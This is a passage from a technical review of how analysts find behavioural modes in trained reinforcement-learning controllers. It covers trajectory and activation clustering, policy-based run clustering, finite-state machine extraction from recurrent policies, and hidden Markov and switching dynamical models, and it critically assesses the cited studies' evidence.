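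Yasui and colleagues describe a temporal constraint that encourages consecutive states to share a cluster, but Ward's method used only the states' positions on the map. The order of the states affected only the choice among the 19 possible cuts of the tree. In a follow-up on three robots, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) acknowledge that a clustering can score well on transition entropy simply because the robot often stays in the same cluster.

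The two cycles seem better candidates for modes than the ten clusters. The longer one lasts about 0.53 seconds, and the difference between one landing and two is easy to describe. But the transition counts can't show what determines which cycle the robot follows. A controller that chose at random each time could produce the same counts as one that followed a fixed pattern of long and short strides. Strict alternation is the one simple pattern that the counts rule out. If the robot alternated between going to cluster 6 and going elsewhere, the two totals would differ by at most one per run, or five overall. The actual totals, excluding the two transitions back to cluster 5, are 244 and 299.

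The 0.87 nats of entropy in cluster 5 measure the detail lost by grouping different states together, not randomness in the controller. The trained network outputs one action for each state, and the simulator adds randomness only at the start of a run, so the full state determines where the robot goes next. Cluster 5 may be two clusters that Ward's method merged, since the robot leans further back in the rows that lead to cluster 6.

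### Fitting a rule to each cluster

Yasui and colleagues fitted a separate Explainable Boosting Machine to each cluster to describe how the controller responds there. This additive model predicts each motor's torque as *f*₁(*s*₁) + *f*₂(*s*₂) + … + *b*, where each *s* is a state variable and *b* is a constant. Each *f* is a curve showing how one variable affects the torque, so a person can inspect the curves one by one. When the robot is in the air in cluster 0, for example, the height and vertical speed of its body strongly affect the torques, which makes sense for a robot preparing to land.

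The fits explain between 61% and 90% of the variance in the actions. The worst fit is in cluster 1, where the front leg lands, and Yasui and colleagues attribute this to sudden impact forces that smooth curves can't follow. They argue that the models only need to capture the controller's main tendencies. That is reasonable for a description, but the scores are hard to interpret as evidence of modes without a comparison. The natural comparison would be with a single additive model fitted to all 5,000 rows and with ten models fitted to arbitrary slices of the stride. If the arbitrary slices did just as well, the good fits would show only that a complicated function is simpler over a small region.

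Of the ten clusters, cluster 5 has the best fit, which means the controller responds most consistently there. It also has the highest transition entropy, so the cluster that follows it is the hardest to predict. How well the evidence supports calling cluster 5 a mode therefore depends on whether modes are defined by consistent responses or by predictable transitions.

Yasui and colleagues also used the models to explain why the cycles diverge at cluster 5. They fitted one model to the rows that led to cluster 0 and another to those that led to cluster 6. The body's pitching speed influenced the torques notably more in the rows that led to cluster 6, and they conclude that the controller switches between the cycles according to this speed. It may well do so, but the models show which variables predict the torques within each group, not what separates the groups. A more direct check would be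 to predict the next cluster from the state alone and see whether pitching speed is enough. Even a perfect prediction would leave open whether the network or the physics of the body causes the switch, because pitching speed also changes how the robot lands.

### Grouping runs by the policy behind them

In the HalfCheetah analysis, the rules were fitted after the clusters. **Policy-Guided K-means** fits clusters and rules together, but it assigns whole runs to clusters instead of single steps. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for collections of runs that come from several unknown policies. Ordinary distances work badly here because two runs of the same policy may look very different if they start in different places, while two policies may produce similar runs that differ in a few important decisions.

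In place of the centre in ordinary k-means, each cluster has a policy. The algorithm looks for the policies and assignments that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Formally, it maximises

Σᵢ Σₜ ln P(*a*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ, policy of run *i*'s cluster),

where *s*ᵢₜ and *a*ᵢₜ are the state and action at step *t* of run *i*, and each run belongs to exactly one cluster. The physics of the environment drops out of the calculation because it is the same whichever policy is acting.

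The algorithm first assigns the runs to clusters at random, then alternates between two steps:

1. For each cluster, train a network to predict the recorded actions from the recorded states. This is behaviour cloning, and the result is a cloned policy.
2. Move each run to the cluster whose cloned policy gives its actions the highest probability.

The procedure stops when no run moves to a different policy. To see how a run is assigned, suppose that one cloned policy gives the three actions in a short run probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. The logarithms add up to -0.43 for the first policy and -2.92 for the second, so the run goes to the first, which has the higher total. Most of the difference comes from the middle step, where the second policy gives the recorded action a probability of only 0.1.

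Hu and colleagues proved that this process must end, because each round improves the total and there are only finitely many ways to assign the runs. The proof assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, which neural network training doesn't guarantee. In their experiments, however, the process always ended within 20 rounds.

The method was tested on public recordings of four simulated robots. Each dataset has a million time steps, half from a mediocre controller and half from an expert one, so the true source of nearly every run is known. Normalised mutual information (NMI) between the clusters and the sources is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if the clusters carry no information about the sources. It was 0.99 for HalfCheetah and Hopper, 0.94 for Walker2d and 0.92 for Ant.

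Some of those tasks were easy. Grouping the runs by total reward alone scored 0.97 on HalfCheetah and 0.86 on Hopper, because experts earn more reward. It scored only 0.23 on Walker2d and 0.05 on Ant, so the results for those two robots are better evidence that the method recognises policies.

The high scores also depended on repeating the whole procedure and keeping the result with the highest total probability, a selection that requires no labels. Single attempts averaged 0.50 on HalfCheetah and 0.26 on Hopper, where only a quarter of them succeeded. At Hopper's rate, five attempts have a 76% chance of including a success, and about 16 attempts have a 99% chance.

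Policy-Guided K-means did badly when policies rarely disagreed. In one test, three policies moved a ball to the same goal by different routes but conflicted only near the start. The method scored 0.12 because a single network could imitate all three with little loss. It scored 0.02 on a grid world where the policies visited, avoided or ignored two special squares. Another method from the same paper compresses each run into a short vector and clusters the vectors. It scored 0.15 and 0.43 on these tasks, but its better groupings did not have lower training losses, so an analyst without labels couldn't have identified them.

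A network that has no memory and outputs one action for each state is a single policy, however varied its behaviour looks, so all its runs are compatible and the correct number of clusters is one. The algorithm might still split the runs, because two small networks can fit different parts of a complicated policy better than one can, but the groups would not be different policies. Whole-run clustering makes more sense for recordings that mix several controllers, such as ones trained with different seeds, or for a controller whose memory can keep it in one mode for a whole run.

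### When several groupings are equally valid

Even with perfect optimisation, the data may not determine which runs belong together. Suppose run A turns left at a junction, run B turns right from exactly the same state, and run C visits no state that appears in A or B. A and B conflict, because no deterministic policy could have produced both. C is compatible with either, so if there are two clusters, it can join A or B, and nothing in the recordings favours one grouping over the other.

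This also explains why no ordinary distance between runs will work. If distance is 1 for runs that conflict and 0 for runs that don't, C is at distance 0 from both A and B, but A and B are at distance 1 from each other, which is impossible for points on a map.

Hu and colleagues showed that the problem is equivalent to graph colouring. Each run is a dot, a line joins any two runs that conflict, and the dots must be coloured so that no line joins two of the same colour. Each colour is a cluster, so any valid colouring with *K* colours is a valid grouping into *K* policies. Many graphs have several valid colourings that differ by more than a swap of colours. The problem is NP-complete in general, and no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

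In the example, only the placement of C is ambiguous, but sometimes the policies themselves are uncertain. Suppose each run passes through just one of two junctions, and the recordings include both turns at both junctions. The runs could come from one policy that always turns left and another that always turns right. They could equally come from one policy that turns left at the first junction and right at the second, and another that does the opposite. Both pairs explain every run perfectly. If all four kinds of run are equally common, knowing a run's cluster under one explanation doesn't help predict its cluster under the other.

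In their main text, Hu and colleagues reply that realistic data can still give stable and meaningful answers. The high scores on the four robots support this, although a mediocre runner and an expert probably differ at most moments of a run. But in the appendix, they report that the problem often appears in practical datasets. In one test, four policies each collected a particular numbered ball, while the balls swapped places at random among four fixed positions. The algorithm almost always grouped the runs by the ball's position instead of its number, because going to a fixed place is easier for a network to learn. It found the intended grouping only when it started from a grouping that was already close to it (an NMI above 0.6).

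Both groupings in that test describe the runs correctly, but they would lead an operator to different predictions. An operator who thinks a policy goes for ball 3 will be wrong about the next run if the policy actually goes to the top left corner. The best remedy is probably to collect more informative runs. If the analyst can start every controller from the same set of states, as Remman and Lekkas did with one controller on Mountain Car, the policies have more chances to conflict. With fixed recordings, the analyst can at least compare each run's probability under its best and second-best policies, and mark runs like C as undecided when the two are nearly equal.

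In continuous control, two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state. Hardly any runs strictly conflict, then, and a single policy could explain them all if its actions changed sharply enough between nearby states. The clusters therefore depend on how smoothly the cloned networks' outputs vary between nearby states, which depends on the networks' size and training. An analyst should repeat the clustering with networks of different sizes before relying on it.

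### Several agents and anonymous data

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies groups of agents that act together. Its method uses only recorded states and actions to learn one vector for the group's joint behaviour in a run and another for each agent's own behaviour. One test compared two training runs that had earned similar rewards in a simple task where three agents each move to one of three hills. Only one agent behaved the same way in both runs. On OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the method's clusters closely matched labels that human experts had given to saved versions of the agents.

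*K-SHAP* (Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2023) addresses a harder case, in which the data are single state-action pairs with no record of who produced them, as in public stock market data. It trains one model to imitate all the traders at once, calculates how much each state variable contributed to each predicted action, and applies k-means to these contributions. In a simulated market with three trading strategies, this gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match with the true strategies and 0 is the level expected by chance. Plain k-means on the states and actions scored 0.00. With six strategies, K-SHAP's score fell to 0.15.

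## Clustering hidden activations

Clustering states and actions groups situations by physical measurements such as metres, radians or motor torque, but a network may group the same situations quite differently. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that picks up divers and has to surface for air. Surfacing refills the oxygen tank if a diver is aboard but costs a life if not, and only a few pixels show whether there is a diver aboard. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) uses this example to show that nearly identical images can call for opposite actions. Clustering the images would probably put them together, but a network that plays well has to separate them somewhere between input and output.

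Inputs can also form distinct clusters when the controller's behaviour doesn't vary. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained a network to play Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and found that it pressed Up at every step, whatever was on the screen. Clustering the screen images might produce dozens of traffic patterns, none of which affect what the network does.

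### What the last layer contains

Analysts usually cluster the last hidden layer because it is closest to the action. In many networks, the action is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs, which the network may then squash to fit the actuator's limits. Suppose the layer has two units, both with a weight of 1. Activations of (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 2.8 apart but both sum to 4, while (3, 1) and (3, 2) are only 1 apart but sum to 4 and 5. Clustering by distance would therefore tend to group (3, 1) with (3, 2) rather than with (1, 3), even though (3, 1) and (1, 3) lead to the same action.

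The problem gets worse with more units. Remman and Lekkas's Mountain Car policy has 64 units and one action, so its activations can change in 63 independent directions without changing the mean action. The policy also has no memory, so it can't carry these differences to the next step. Two groups that differ only in those directions therefore behave the same. Before interpreting groups in a last layer, the analyst should check that the actions differ between them, or at least that the actions respond differently to small changes in the state.

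ReLU networks allow a more direct comparison of responses, because each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. As long as the same units in every layer stay on, the action (before any squashing) is a single linear function of the state. States with the same on/off pattern therefore share a rule, which is close to what a behavioural mode is supposed to be. But a network of ordinary size can have thousands of patterns, so the analyst still has to decide which are similar enough to merge.

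### Maps read by eye

Zahavy and colleagues provided the standard early example of this kind of analysis, using deep Q-networks (DQNs) that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. A DQN estimates how much score each possible action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. Zahavy's team recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and then used t-SNE to draw a map. They coloured the map by features such as the position of the ball or the oxygen level, clicked on points to see the matching images, and marked the groups by eye, without a clustering algorithm.

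In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map had separate groups for digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall and for play after the ball got above it. Another group came from a bug that sometimes lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high expected score as states with a finished tunnel, which suggests that it had learned what tends to happen next and not just what the screen looks like. In Seaquest, the map separated states by whether a diver was aboard, and the network had learned not to surface without one.

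These groups are plausible, but many of them may reflect how far the game has progressed more than how the player operates. A DQN estimates the expected score for each action as a weighted sum of its last layer's activations, so two situations with the same best action but different expected scores must have different activations. This could explain why the groups in Pacman closely followed the number of bricks left to eat and the expected score. The order of the groups isn't strong evidence of modes either. Zahavy and colleagues found that once the Breakout player began digging, it stayed in the digging groups until the tunnel was finished, but the game largely forces this order, because the ball can't normally get above the wall without a tunnel.

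The method also depends heavily on the analyst, who has to program the features for each game. Colouring the map by oxygen can reveal only groups that differ in oxygen. Two analysts could easily draw different borders on the same map, and t-SNE could also give them different maps.

### Clustering pieces of runs

Remman and Lekkas replaced the hand-drawn borders with an algorithm. They trained their Mountain Car policy for 100,000 time steps and kept the best of the versions saved along the way. After they had run it from the 100 starting states and reduced the 64 activations to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, each run was a path through a 13-dimensional space. They then clustered pieces of these paths with TRACLUS, an algorithm that other researchers have used to find common stretches in the tracks of hurricanes and wild animals. The procedure has five steps:

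1. Cut each path wherever its course changes sharply, and replace each piece with a straight line segment.
2. Measure the distance between segments by combining how far apart they lie sideways, how far apart they lie lengthways and how much their directions differ.
3. Group the segments with a version of DBSCAN, which leaves some of them as noise.
4. Assign each noise segment to the cluster whose nearest few segments are closest to it on average, and repeat until the clusters stop changing.
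5. Plot the clusters by the car's position and velocity, and use knowledge of the task to describe what the policy does in each.

The analyst chooses the radius with the lowest entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. For each candidate radius, the analyst counts every segment's neighbours, including the segment itself, and divides each count by the sum of all the counts to get that segment's share, *p*. Entropy is at its maximum when the shares are equal. This happens when the radius is so small that each segment's only neighbour is itself, or so large that every segment is a neighbour of every other. Low entropy means that some segments have many neighbours and others have few.

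Suppose that, at some radius, four of ten segments are all neighbours of one another and the other six are alone. Counting each segment as its own neighbour, the counts are four 4s and six 1s, which add up to 22 and give an entropy of 3.0 bits, compared with 3.3 for equal shares. The average count is 2.2, which is rounded up to give the number of neighbours required for a core segment, 3. The four neighbouring segments therefore form a cluster, and the other six are noise.

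Setting the requirement near the average is likely to produce a lot of noise, and Remman and Lekkas found that many of their segments were noise. The fourth step then hides the noise. In the example, all six isolated segments would join the only cluster, however far away they were. Rare behaviour is especially likely to disappear this way, so it is safer to leave noise segments unassigned, or at least to plot them in a different colour.

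Remman and Lekkas prefer the 42 clusters they got with PaCMAP to the 17 they got without it, because some of the 17 mixed several behaviours. In one cluster, the car sometimes pushed right while moving right, sometimes pushed left while still moving right, and sometimes pushed left while moving left. But 42 clusters will usually be purer than 17, whatever the method, because they are smaller. It would have been fairer to shrink the radius until TRACLUS also returned about 42 clusters without PaCMAP.

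Also, neither number is likely to be a count of anything inside the network. Position and velocity determine all 64 activations, so the recorded rows lie on a two-dimensional sheet, which curves through enough dimensions that describing it takes 13 principal components. The activations change continuously with the state, so the sheet has no tears, and any gaps between clusters must come from places where the activations change quickly or from states that no run visited. Only the first kind of gap is evidence about the policy. The analyst can tell the two kinds apart by feeding states from inside a gap to the network and checking how quickly the activations change there.

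One of the 42 clusters still seemed to mix behaviours. Remman and Lekkas thought this was because the policy was behaving badly in that region, not because the clustering had failed. They may be right, but if a pure cluster counts as a mode and a mixed cluster counts as a mistake by the policy, no result can count against the method. The suspected mistakes therefore need a separate test.

### Two corrections by hand

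Remman and Lekkas tested two suspected mistakes by overriding the policy's first actions. The return is 100 minus the number of steps the car takes to reach the goal.

| Starting position and velocity | Forced actions | Return before | Return after | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.35 and 0.028 | Full left for 1 step | 17 | 22 | 5 of 83 |
| -0.7 and 0 | Full right for 3 steps | 37 | 41 | 4 of 63 |

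In the run from -0.35, the policy first pushed right, in the same cluster as another run that went on to reach the goal directly. It then turned back and took another swing. By the game's equations, a car at position -0.35 needs a velocity of about 0.0282 to reach the goal directly at full power. A car at 0.028 is slightly too slow, so the push to the right was wasted and the policy was correct to turn back. In the run from -0.7, the car started at rest on the left-hand slope, high enough to reach the goal directly if it pushed right all the way. The policy lost time by changing the direction of its push near the start.

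Mountain Car is deterministic, so repeating these runs would give the same returns, and the policy was not optimal from these two starting states. But Remman and Lekkas picked both states after looking at the clusters and tested only one run from each, so the results don't show that the same override would help elsewhere in the same cluster. It could easily do harm, since a car at -0.35 that is only a little faster should go right. They also don't show that the clustering was needed. Remman and Lekkas concede that knowledge of the task would have been enough to find the problem in such a simple environment.

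A stronger test would take only 200 extra runs. From each of the 100 starting states, the analyst could force full left on the first step in one run and full right in another. If the clusters are informative, the starts that improve should be concentrated in the clusters that looked suspicious.

### A clustering module inside the player

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) built the clustering into the game-playing agent itself to avoid the instability of t-SNE and the manual labelling that Zahavy and colleagues had needed. They used Procgen, a set of games whose levels vary, because in Atari games with fixed scenes, groups may reflect similar pixels more than similar meaning. The work appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*.

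The module maps the features the network extracts from the screen to a point on a plane. A codebook holds eight points on the same plane, and each game state gets the number of the nearest one. K-means assigns rows to centres by the same rule, but here the map and the codebook are trained along with the player. The module then combines the chosen code with the original features and passes the result to the part of the network that picks the action. A control factor keeps the module's influence small at first and increases it as training continues.

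In the game Ninja, the clusters included one for small jumps and another for touching a mushroom. Human raters mostly agreed with the descriptions, although "touching a mushroom" sounds more like a situation than a way of behaving. The eight codes divide the whole plane whether or not it has gaps, so the number of clusters reflects the size of the codebook. Zhang and colleagues found that changing this size did not make the player worse, which suggests that the game does not require a particular number of clusters.

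Zhang and colleagues present stability as a major advantage of their map over t-SNE. The map kept its well-separated groups when they halved the number of samples or changed the random seed, while the t-SNE groups were sensitive to both. However, the seed test used a trained model and repeated only the plotting, so it changed the analysis seed but not the training seed.

The learned map could hardly have failed such a test, because it is a fixed formula once training is over. If it sends a state to the point (1.2, -0.4), it will always send that state there, whatever the seed and whatever other states are in the sample. t-SNE has no such formula and works out a new layout every time. A fixed map lets an analyst place new runs on the same plane as old ones, but its stability does not show whether another player, trained in the same way from a different seed, would develop the same eight groups.

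To find out, the analyst would have to train several players with different seeds, give them the same recorded images and compare the resulting labels. The team's public repository, *semantic_rl*, includes trained players for Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper, but they all have the same training seed, 2021.

The module also changes the network it is meant to explain. The part of the network that picks actions receives the code, so training can make the player rely on it, and the features may adapt to make the code more useful. Blocking the module's training signal would protect the features, but the player could still learn to use the code. Zhang and colleagues report scores comparable to ordinary players' scores, but players can earn the same score in different ways.

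How much this matters depends on the purpose. If the player will be deployed with the module, the code is the closest thing to an autopilot's mode variable that a learned controller is likely to have, and a display could show it. Adding the module to an existing controller and retraining would produce a different controller, so this approach can't be used to audit the original.

### Turning memory into a finite set of states

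In a recurrent controller, a difference between two hidden states can matter even if it has no effect on the current action, because it can still lead to different actions later. Koul and colleagues group hidden states by rounding them, in the following way:

1. Run the controller and record its hidden states, along with the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train a small network to compress each hidden state into a short code, round every number in the code to -1, 0 or 1, and reconstruct the original hidden state from the rounded code. Train another to do the same for the observation features.
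3. Insert both networks into the controller, so that it has to work with the reconstructions. If it performs worse, train it further to match the original controller's action probabilities.
4. Run the modified controller and list every code that occurs. Each hidden-state code becomes one state of a finite machine, with a table that gives the next state for each observation code.
5. Merge as many states as possible without changing the machine's recorded behaviour.

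The result is a Moore machine, which has a finite number of states and a fixed action for each. A code of 64 three-valued numbers could take about 3 × 10³⁰ values (3⁶⁴), but a controller trained to play Pong used only about 380 of them.

Inserting the codes into the controller has an advantage over ordinary clustering, because the score drops if the rounding has discarded something the controller needs. In Pong, the score fell only from 21 to 20, and further training restored it. In Breakout, it fell from 773 to between 25 and 85, and further training raised it only to around 400. The main problem was that the modified player never pressed the button needed to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks, which is a rare event. The Breakout machine therefore describes a heavily retrained player that lacks part of the original's behaviour.

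Koul and colleagues also tested the method on planted modes. They built environments that switch between four hidden modes, with one correct action for each. In one version, the current observation is enough to identify the mode. In another, the observations are useless and the player has to keep track of time. The last version requires both. They extracted machines with four different code sizes for each version:

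| What the player needs | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 6 or 7 | 4 |
| Memory only | 12 or 13 | 10 |
| Both | 23 to 91 | 10 (50 in one case) |

(For the memory-only version, the published table also has an entry with 5 states before merging and 10 after. This must be an error, because merging can't add states.)

Eleven of the twelve machines matched the smallest correct machine exactly, which is unusually good evidence that a method can recover the structure that is there. But in the versions that require memory, the correct machine has ten states for four modes, because the player has to count how long the current mode has lasted and one mode can therefore take up several states. An analyst who treated each state as a mode would report too many modes.

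### When merging hides the difference

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the last step, merging, combines states with quite different meanings, even though it preserves the machine's recorded behaviour. In Pong and Bowling, for example, images from clearly different moments of play all led to the same state of the merged machine.

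The likely reason is that most of the machine's table is empty. One of their Pong machines had 383 states and 369 observation codes, which makes over 141,000 combinations, and the recorded games contain only a small fraction of these. The merging algorithm can fill in the rest however it likes. A machine with three states shows how this works:

| State | Action | Recorded observation | Next state |
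|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up | 1 | B |
| B | Down | 2 | C |
| C | Up | 3 | A |

A and C have the same action, and no observation occurs in both, so the recordings allow the algorithm to merge them. If A is returning a serve and C is waiting for a new point, the merged machine no longer distinguishes the two. The algorithm could not merge them if the recordings also included observation 1 in state C, followed by another Up, because observation 1 would then lead the merged state to two different actions.

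This affects one of the best-known findings about these machines. Koul and colleagues concluded from a merged machine with three states that their Pong player responded to the current image and needed no memory. Danesh and colleagues looked at the 383-state Pong machine before merging and found that it followed a fixed sequence, in which the next state never depended on the image. After merging, the machine had three states, and the next state depended on the image in all of them. The same play is therefore consistent with a player that ignores the screen and with one that has no memory. In a deterministic game, each moment of a fixed sequence always comes with the same image, so a rule based on the time and a rule based on the image can produce identical actions.

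Danesh and colleagues recommend starting from the unmerged machine and collapsing only the stretches where it has no choice of next state. This leaves the decision points, where the observation determines what happens next. In another Pong machine, this left a single decision point, which the player reached once in every round and which led to one of three loops. The choice of loop made no difference to the result, although the loops might look like three modes. The machine still scored 21 when the researchers forced it to take the same loop every time. The network did distinguish the loops, and they produced different actions, but the images that led to them were almost identical, differing mainly in a tiny shift of the ball between odd and even rounds.

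The same was true of all seven Atari games studied. After pruning removed the unnecessary branches, none of the machines needed the observations. These versions of the games were deterministic, which makes such memorised sequences possible. Results were mixed on the tasks with random variation, which are closer to robots and vehicles. For CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a machine with four states and two decision points kept the full score of 500. For Lunar Lander, a task of landing a spacecraft, one machine had 1,426 states and 195 decision points, of which pruning removed only 11.

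Lunar Lander also shows that merging can lower performance when events vary. Another of its machines scored 205 before merging and 147 afterwards, with 19 states. Some of that gap may be noise, but a drop is expected because merging preserves behaviour only for combinations in the table, and a game with random variation keeps producing new ones. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes had few codes in common, so the method did not produce an easily interpretable machine.

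### Recovering a known machine exactly

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a trained network's hidden states can form a true finite machine. Its controllers move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and learn by imitating an expert program. The training data include what the expert reads, writes and does, but not its internal states. One expert has 15 internal states and can carry out the instructions of any Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) written on the grid. A network with 4,335 parameters learned to imitate this expert from 75 examples with inputs of at most five symbols. It then worked on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested, including for five programs it had never seen.

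The researchers then used a distance measure to group the trained network's hidden states and turned the groups into a finite controller. They proved that the extracted controllers do exactly what the experts do on inputs of any length, for binary and decimal arithmetic and the Turing machine task. Extending the proof to the networks themselves requires further assumptions about stability, which the researchers supported with experiments. The assumptions are presumably needed because small errors could build up during a long run until a hidden state drifts out of its group.

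The conditions were about as favourable as possible, because the inputs and outputs were discrete symbols and the networks were trained to imitate programs with a finite number of states. A walking robot trained by trial and error isn't imitating such a program, so there may be no exact finite-state machine to recover. But anyone who plans to cluster a robot's hidden states can first test the procedure on a network trained to imitate a known machine. If the procedure can't recover that machine's states, its clusters for the robot deserve little trust.

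## Segmenting runs in time with switching models, options and skills

Clustering single rows does not discourage neighbouring steps from getting different labels, which is why most of the HalfCheetah regimes lasted only one control step. An operator who learns that a robot is in a recovery mode will expect it to still be in that mode a moment later. Switching models build in this expectation by dividing a run into stretches of time, each governed by one rule.

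### Hidden Markov models

A **hidden Markov model** (HMM) assumes that the system is always in one of *K* modes, which the recording doesn't show directly. It has three parts:

- a starting probability for each mode
- a transition matrix, whose entry in row *j* and column *k* is the probability of moving from mode *j* to mode *k* at the next step
- an emission distribution for each mode, which gives the probability of each possible measurement while the system is in that mode

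The diagonal of the matrix holds the self-transition probabilities. A self-transition probability *p* gives a mean dwell time of 1/(1 − *p*) steps, as for the HalfCheetah clusters, so 0.9 gives 10 steps and 0.98 gives 50. The chance of staying exactly *n* steps is *p*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *p*), so individual visits vary widely around the mean. At 0.98, half end within 35 steps, and about one in twenty lasts more than 150.

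To see how persistence changes the labels, suppose that a robot is either walking or recovering from a stumble, and that both modes have a self-transition probability of 0.98. Its body tilts sharply on 10% of steps while walking and on 80% while recovering. Taken alone, every sharp tilt would be labelled recovery, because it is eight times as likely in that mode. But in the HMM, a short visit to recovery also needs a switch in and a switch out, which together multiply the probability by (0.02/0.98)², or 1/2,401, relative to staying in walking. Three sharp tilts in a row favour recovery by a factor of only 8³ = 512, so the HMM still labels them walking, while four favour it by 4,096 and are labelled recovery. If the self-transition probability were 0.5, the HMM would label each step on its own.

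The usual fitting procedure, Baum-Welch, alternates between labelling and estimating, much as k-means does:

1. Start from a guess at the three parts, for example from a clustering of single rows.
2. Pass forwards through each run, calculating how well each mode at each step fits everything up to that point. Pass backwards to do the same for everything after it. Together, the passes give the probability of each mode at each step, given the whole run.
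3. Re-estimate the transition matrix from the expected number of switches, and each emission distribution from the rows, weighted by how probably they belong to that mode.
4. Repeat until the likelihood (the probability of the recorded data under the model) stops rising.

The two passes make the calculation feasible. A run of 1,000 steps with 5 modes has 5¹⁰⁰⁰ possible mode sequences, but each pass takes only about 5² × 1,000 = 25,000 operations. As with k-means, the analyst should run the procedure from several starting points.

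### Modes with their own dynamics

In a basic HMM, each mode produces measurements scattered around a fixed value. This suits a robot standing still, but a walking robot passes through a whole cycle of postures, and an HMM may well split the stride into phases. An **autoregressive HMM** instead defines a mode by how the state changes. In the linear version, mode *k* predicts the next state as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₖ*x*ₜ + *b*ₖ + noise,

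where the matrix *A*ₖ and the vector *b*ₖ belong to the mode. For example, suppose that a coasting vehicle keeps 95% of its speed from one step to the next, and that an accelerating one also gains 0.5 m/s. From 4 m/s, the vehicle will be doing 3.8 m/s if it is coasting and 4.3 if it is accelerating. Clustering by speed can't separate these modes, because both pass through 4 m/s. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, however, a next speed of 3.8 is over 250,000 times as likely under coasting, so a single step almost settles the matter.

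A **switching linear dynamical system** also assumes the state is hidden. A few continuous variables follow the current mode's linear rule, and the measurements are a noisy function of them. This helps when the recording consists of video frames or hundreds of hidden activations.

The basic version of each of these models switches modes at random, with fixed probabilities. A controller without memory can't switch this way, because its modes have to be regions of its input space. Recurrent versions let the probability of switching depend on the continuous state. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) points out that removing the randomness from these versions gives a piecewise linear function in which each mode is a region of the state space.

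Recurrent switching models can perform much better than models with fixed switching probabilities. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, trained both kinds on 10,000 videos of a ball bouncing in a box, with its four directions of travel as the modes to be recovered. The model with fixed probabilities labelled the modes in new videos with an F1 score of 0.87 (1 is perfect). Its score fell to 0.36 when it had to predict the modes in the next 36 frames, because it could not connect a change of direction with reaching a wall. The recurrent version scored 1.00 for labelling and 0.93 for prediction. Every switching model in the comparison was given the number of modes in advance.

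In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), Smith, Linderman and Sussillo applied the idea to hidden states by training a recurrent network together with a switching linear model of it. Because the two are trained together, this method, like the clustering module inside the game player, can't be used to audit an existing controller. An analyst can instead fit a switching model to hidden states recorded from the trained controller.

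Modes defined by dynamics also describe the body as much as the controller. On Mountain Car, gravity's effect changes with the slope, so a switching linear model would probably use several modes to approximate the effect of the hill's curve, even if the controller followed the one-line rule. A mode can also persist for reasons outside the controller. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to forage in a simulated world. The agents first explored widely, then returned to places they remembered, and they slept for about 26% of the time. Any switching model would find a long-lasting sleep mode, but the simulation's rules immobilise a sleeping agent. The shift from exploring to revisiting is the more interesting candidate because the rules don't require it.

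### Priors that favour long dwell times

Fitted modes may not persist even when persistence is built into the model. In *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2009) tried to work out who spoke when in recorded meetings without knowing how many people were present. They started from an HMM with no upper limit on the number of modes, which tended to split one speaker into several redundant modes and switch rapidly between them.

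Their remedy was a **sticky prior**, which adds weight to staying in the same mode before the model sees any data. The expected probability of moving from mode *j* to mode *k* becomes

(*αβ*ₖ + *κ*) / (*α* + *κ*) if *j* = *k*, and *αβ*ₖ / (*α* + *κ*) otherwise.

Here *β*ₖ is mode *k*'s overall popularity, *α* sets how closely each row of the transition matrix follows those popularities, and *κ* is the extra weight on staying. If *α* is 2 and a mode's popularity is 0.1, then with *κ* = 0 its expected self-transition probability is 0.1, which corresponds to a dwell time of 1.1 steps. With *κ* = 98, the probability rises to 98.2/100 = 0.982 and the dwell time to about 56 steps. Emily Fox and colleagues inferred *κ* from the data along with everything else, which is safer than picking a value by hand.

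The same effect is possible without a transition matrix. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) assigns each frame of a run to the most similar of *K* prototypes and adds a penalty whenever two frames within a chosen distance in time get different labels. If the distance is 2% of a 1,000-step run, labels that last much less than 20 steps incur a large penalty.

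Both approaches can create the persistence that the analyst hopes to find, and they can also erase short modes. A strong preference for long dwell times will absorb a four-step emergency manoeuvre into the surrounding segments, even though it may matter more than anything else in the recording. Refitting with several strengths of the prior is a useful check, because dwell times that rise in step with *κ* mostly reflect the prior.

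Under any HMM, sticky or not, the length of a visit to a state follows a geometric distribution, so the most likely length is one step. This suited the meetings, where speaking times roughly followed such a distribution, with a mean of about 2.5 seconds. A robot's jump takes about the same time whenever it happens, so a semi-Markov model, which has an explicit distribution of durations, would describe it better.

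### When data can determine the modes

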